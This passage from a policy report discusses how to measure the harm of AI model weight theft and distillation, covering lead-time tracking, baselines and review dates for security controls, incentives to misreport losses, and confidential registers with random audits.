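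The closed model's owner is best placed to run this experiment. It can add a copy trained on the model's hidden reasoning to measure how much protection hiding that reasoning provides. H.R. 8283 exempts training that the owner authorises, so an outside evaluator could take part. If the owner worries that the results would teach rivals how to distil its model, it could publish the saving and keep the method private. Its commercial objections would be harder to overcome, because a small saving would weaken its case for sanctions and a large one would worry its investors.

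### Measure lead time on a schedule

Published estimates of how far followers trail the leaders are hard to compare. IAPS reported in spring 2026 that the British government put leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind, a wider gap than the AI Security Institute's July estimate for cyber skills. The difference may be due partly to progress between the two estimates and partly to which skills were measured.

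A testing body could measure how long followers take to match leading models by giving every new model the same private questions each month and recording when each follower reaches each score. Developers would confidentially report when they finished each model, since a thief may copy it long before release. These data would narrow the estimate of what the thief gains. Developers will be reluctant to share completion dates, because the dates reveal how far ahead their unreleased work is.

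A regular series would also help after a known theft. If the suspected taker's lag falls from six months to two soon afterwards, while other followers' lags stay at six, the four-month difference is some evidence of what the theft was worth. The taker might have made its own discovery at the same time, so one case proves little, but ten such cases would be informative.

### Introduce controls with a baseline and a review date

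Thefts are too rare to show directly whether a control works. If five laboratories together suffered one theft a year and a rule halved that rate, researchers would need more than 40 years of records before the rule and more than 40 after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop, even if they knew of every theft.

The number of known thefts can mislead, because it can rise while the actual number falls. Suppose a laboratory suffers four thefts a year and detects a quarter of them, so it knows of one. If a new rule cuts thefts to two a year and raises detection to three-quarters, the laboratory will know of 1.5 a year on average, 50% more than before.

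Security tests produce results much sooner. If testers obtain the dummy file in 24 of 40 attempts before the rule and 12 of 40 after it, the drop is probably not due to chance. The testers have to be equally skilled in both rounds, and the laboratory must not know when they are coming. Attack tools also improve from year to year, so a before-and-after comparison could make a good rule look useless. To allow for that, the agency could introduce the rule at different laboratories in random order, a few months apart, and compare those that have adopted it with those still waiting.

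The agency should write down beforehand what result would end the rule. In the earlier example, the expensive security measures cost $480 million a year and a theft would do $12 billion of harm, so they have to cut the yearly chance of theft by:

$480 million / $12 billion = 4 percentage points

Without the measures, the chance of theft is 8%, so they must halve it. If thieves' success falls in proportion to testers' success, the agency can decide now to keep the measures after two years only if testers succeed at most half as often as before. It should also collect data on the costs from the start, including researchers' waiting time and sales by country. The June order against Anthropic was issued without such a baseline, which is one reason its effect on foreign customers is still unclear.

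China's temporary registration could provide a baseline for its proposed solar export controls, because it started while the revised catalogue was still a draft. It includes transfers already under way and stays in place until the catalogue takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Begins Temporary Registration as It Proposes Solar Export Controls* (2026). The ministry will therefore know roughly what companies were exporting before the controls. Those figures may be unusually high, though, because companies that expect a restriction have reason to hurry their exports.

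Officials may resist a review date more than companies do, since the review could show that their rule failed.

### Who benefits from a wrong number

A victim has different reasons to shade the figure for different audiences. A developer that tells investors a theft was immaterial may tell a court that it lost $1 billion, then cite even larger losses when it asks Congress for sanctions on the rival it accuses. Other holders of data have interests of their own:

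| Source | Best use | Reason to overstate | Reason to understate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and European incident reports | Serious breaches | Little | Publicity, lawsuits and fines |
| Laboratories' distillation records | Campaigns and accounts | Sanctions would hurt competitors | Customers may doubt the defences |
| H.R. 8283 assessment | Attacks and their consequences | Larger harm supports more staff and powers | Companies may withhold cases |
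| China's export registrations | Prices of lawful transfers | Little | A small deal attracts less scrutiny |
| Insurers' claims | Response costs and effects of basic security | Policyholders want larger payouts | Insurers want smaller ones |

The register's rules could require a company to file every loss figure it gives to a court, an insurer, investors or lawmakers, which would expose any inconsistencies. An analyst who sees losses of zero and $1 billion reported for the same theft can ask what each figure includes. Companies would dislike this rule more than any other, so compliance might have to be a condition of asking for sanctions.

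Agencies need checks too, because officials can use a large total to argue for a higher rank, as Cohen did, or for more powers. IAPS notes that a committee amendment to H.R. 8283 moved the assessment from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce has the technical staff, but its Bureau of Industry and Security also runs export controls, so it would be measuring the harm that justifies its own restrictions. A statistical agency should approve the method before anyone sees the results.

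American law already has a model for keeping such data confidential. When a federal statistical agency collects data from a company under a pledge of confidentiality, other officials may not use them to enforce rules against that company. An agency employee who wilfully discloses the data can go to prison for up to five years. A register with that protection would be less useful to prosecutors, but companies would probably report to it more honestly.

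Removing names may not hide which laboratory reported what when only about five report. If a published total covers two companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The agency could combine several years and publish a range, such as three to eight thefts across all laboratories from 2027 to 2029.

Audits would discourage companies from leaving thefts out. New York's final RAISE Act dropped the third-party audit that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A register could rely on random checks. Five laboratories filing quarterly would make 20 returns a year. If auditors picked five of those returns at random and compared them with the companies' internal records, a laboratory that hid one theft would have a 25% chance of being caught, and one that hid a theft every quarter would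 have about a 72% chance. A company that reports a theft late because it has only just discovered it should face no penalty, or it will have a reason to stop looking.

Each published estimate should include its method, range, median loss and the share of the total that comes from the largest entry. It should also separate the losses companies recorded from the amounts analysts assumed. If the agency publishes a loss of $3 billion, readers need to know whether $2.5 billion of it comes from one company's claim or from a multiplier for undetected thefts.
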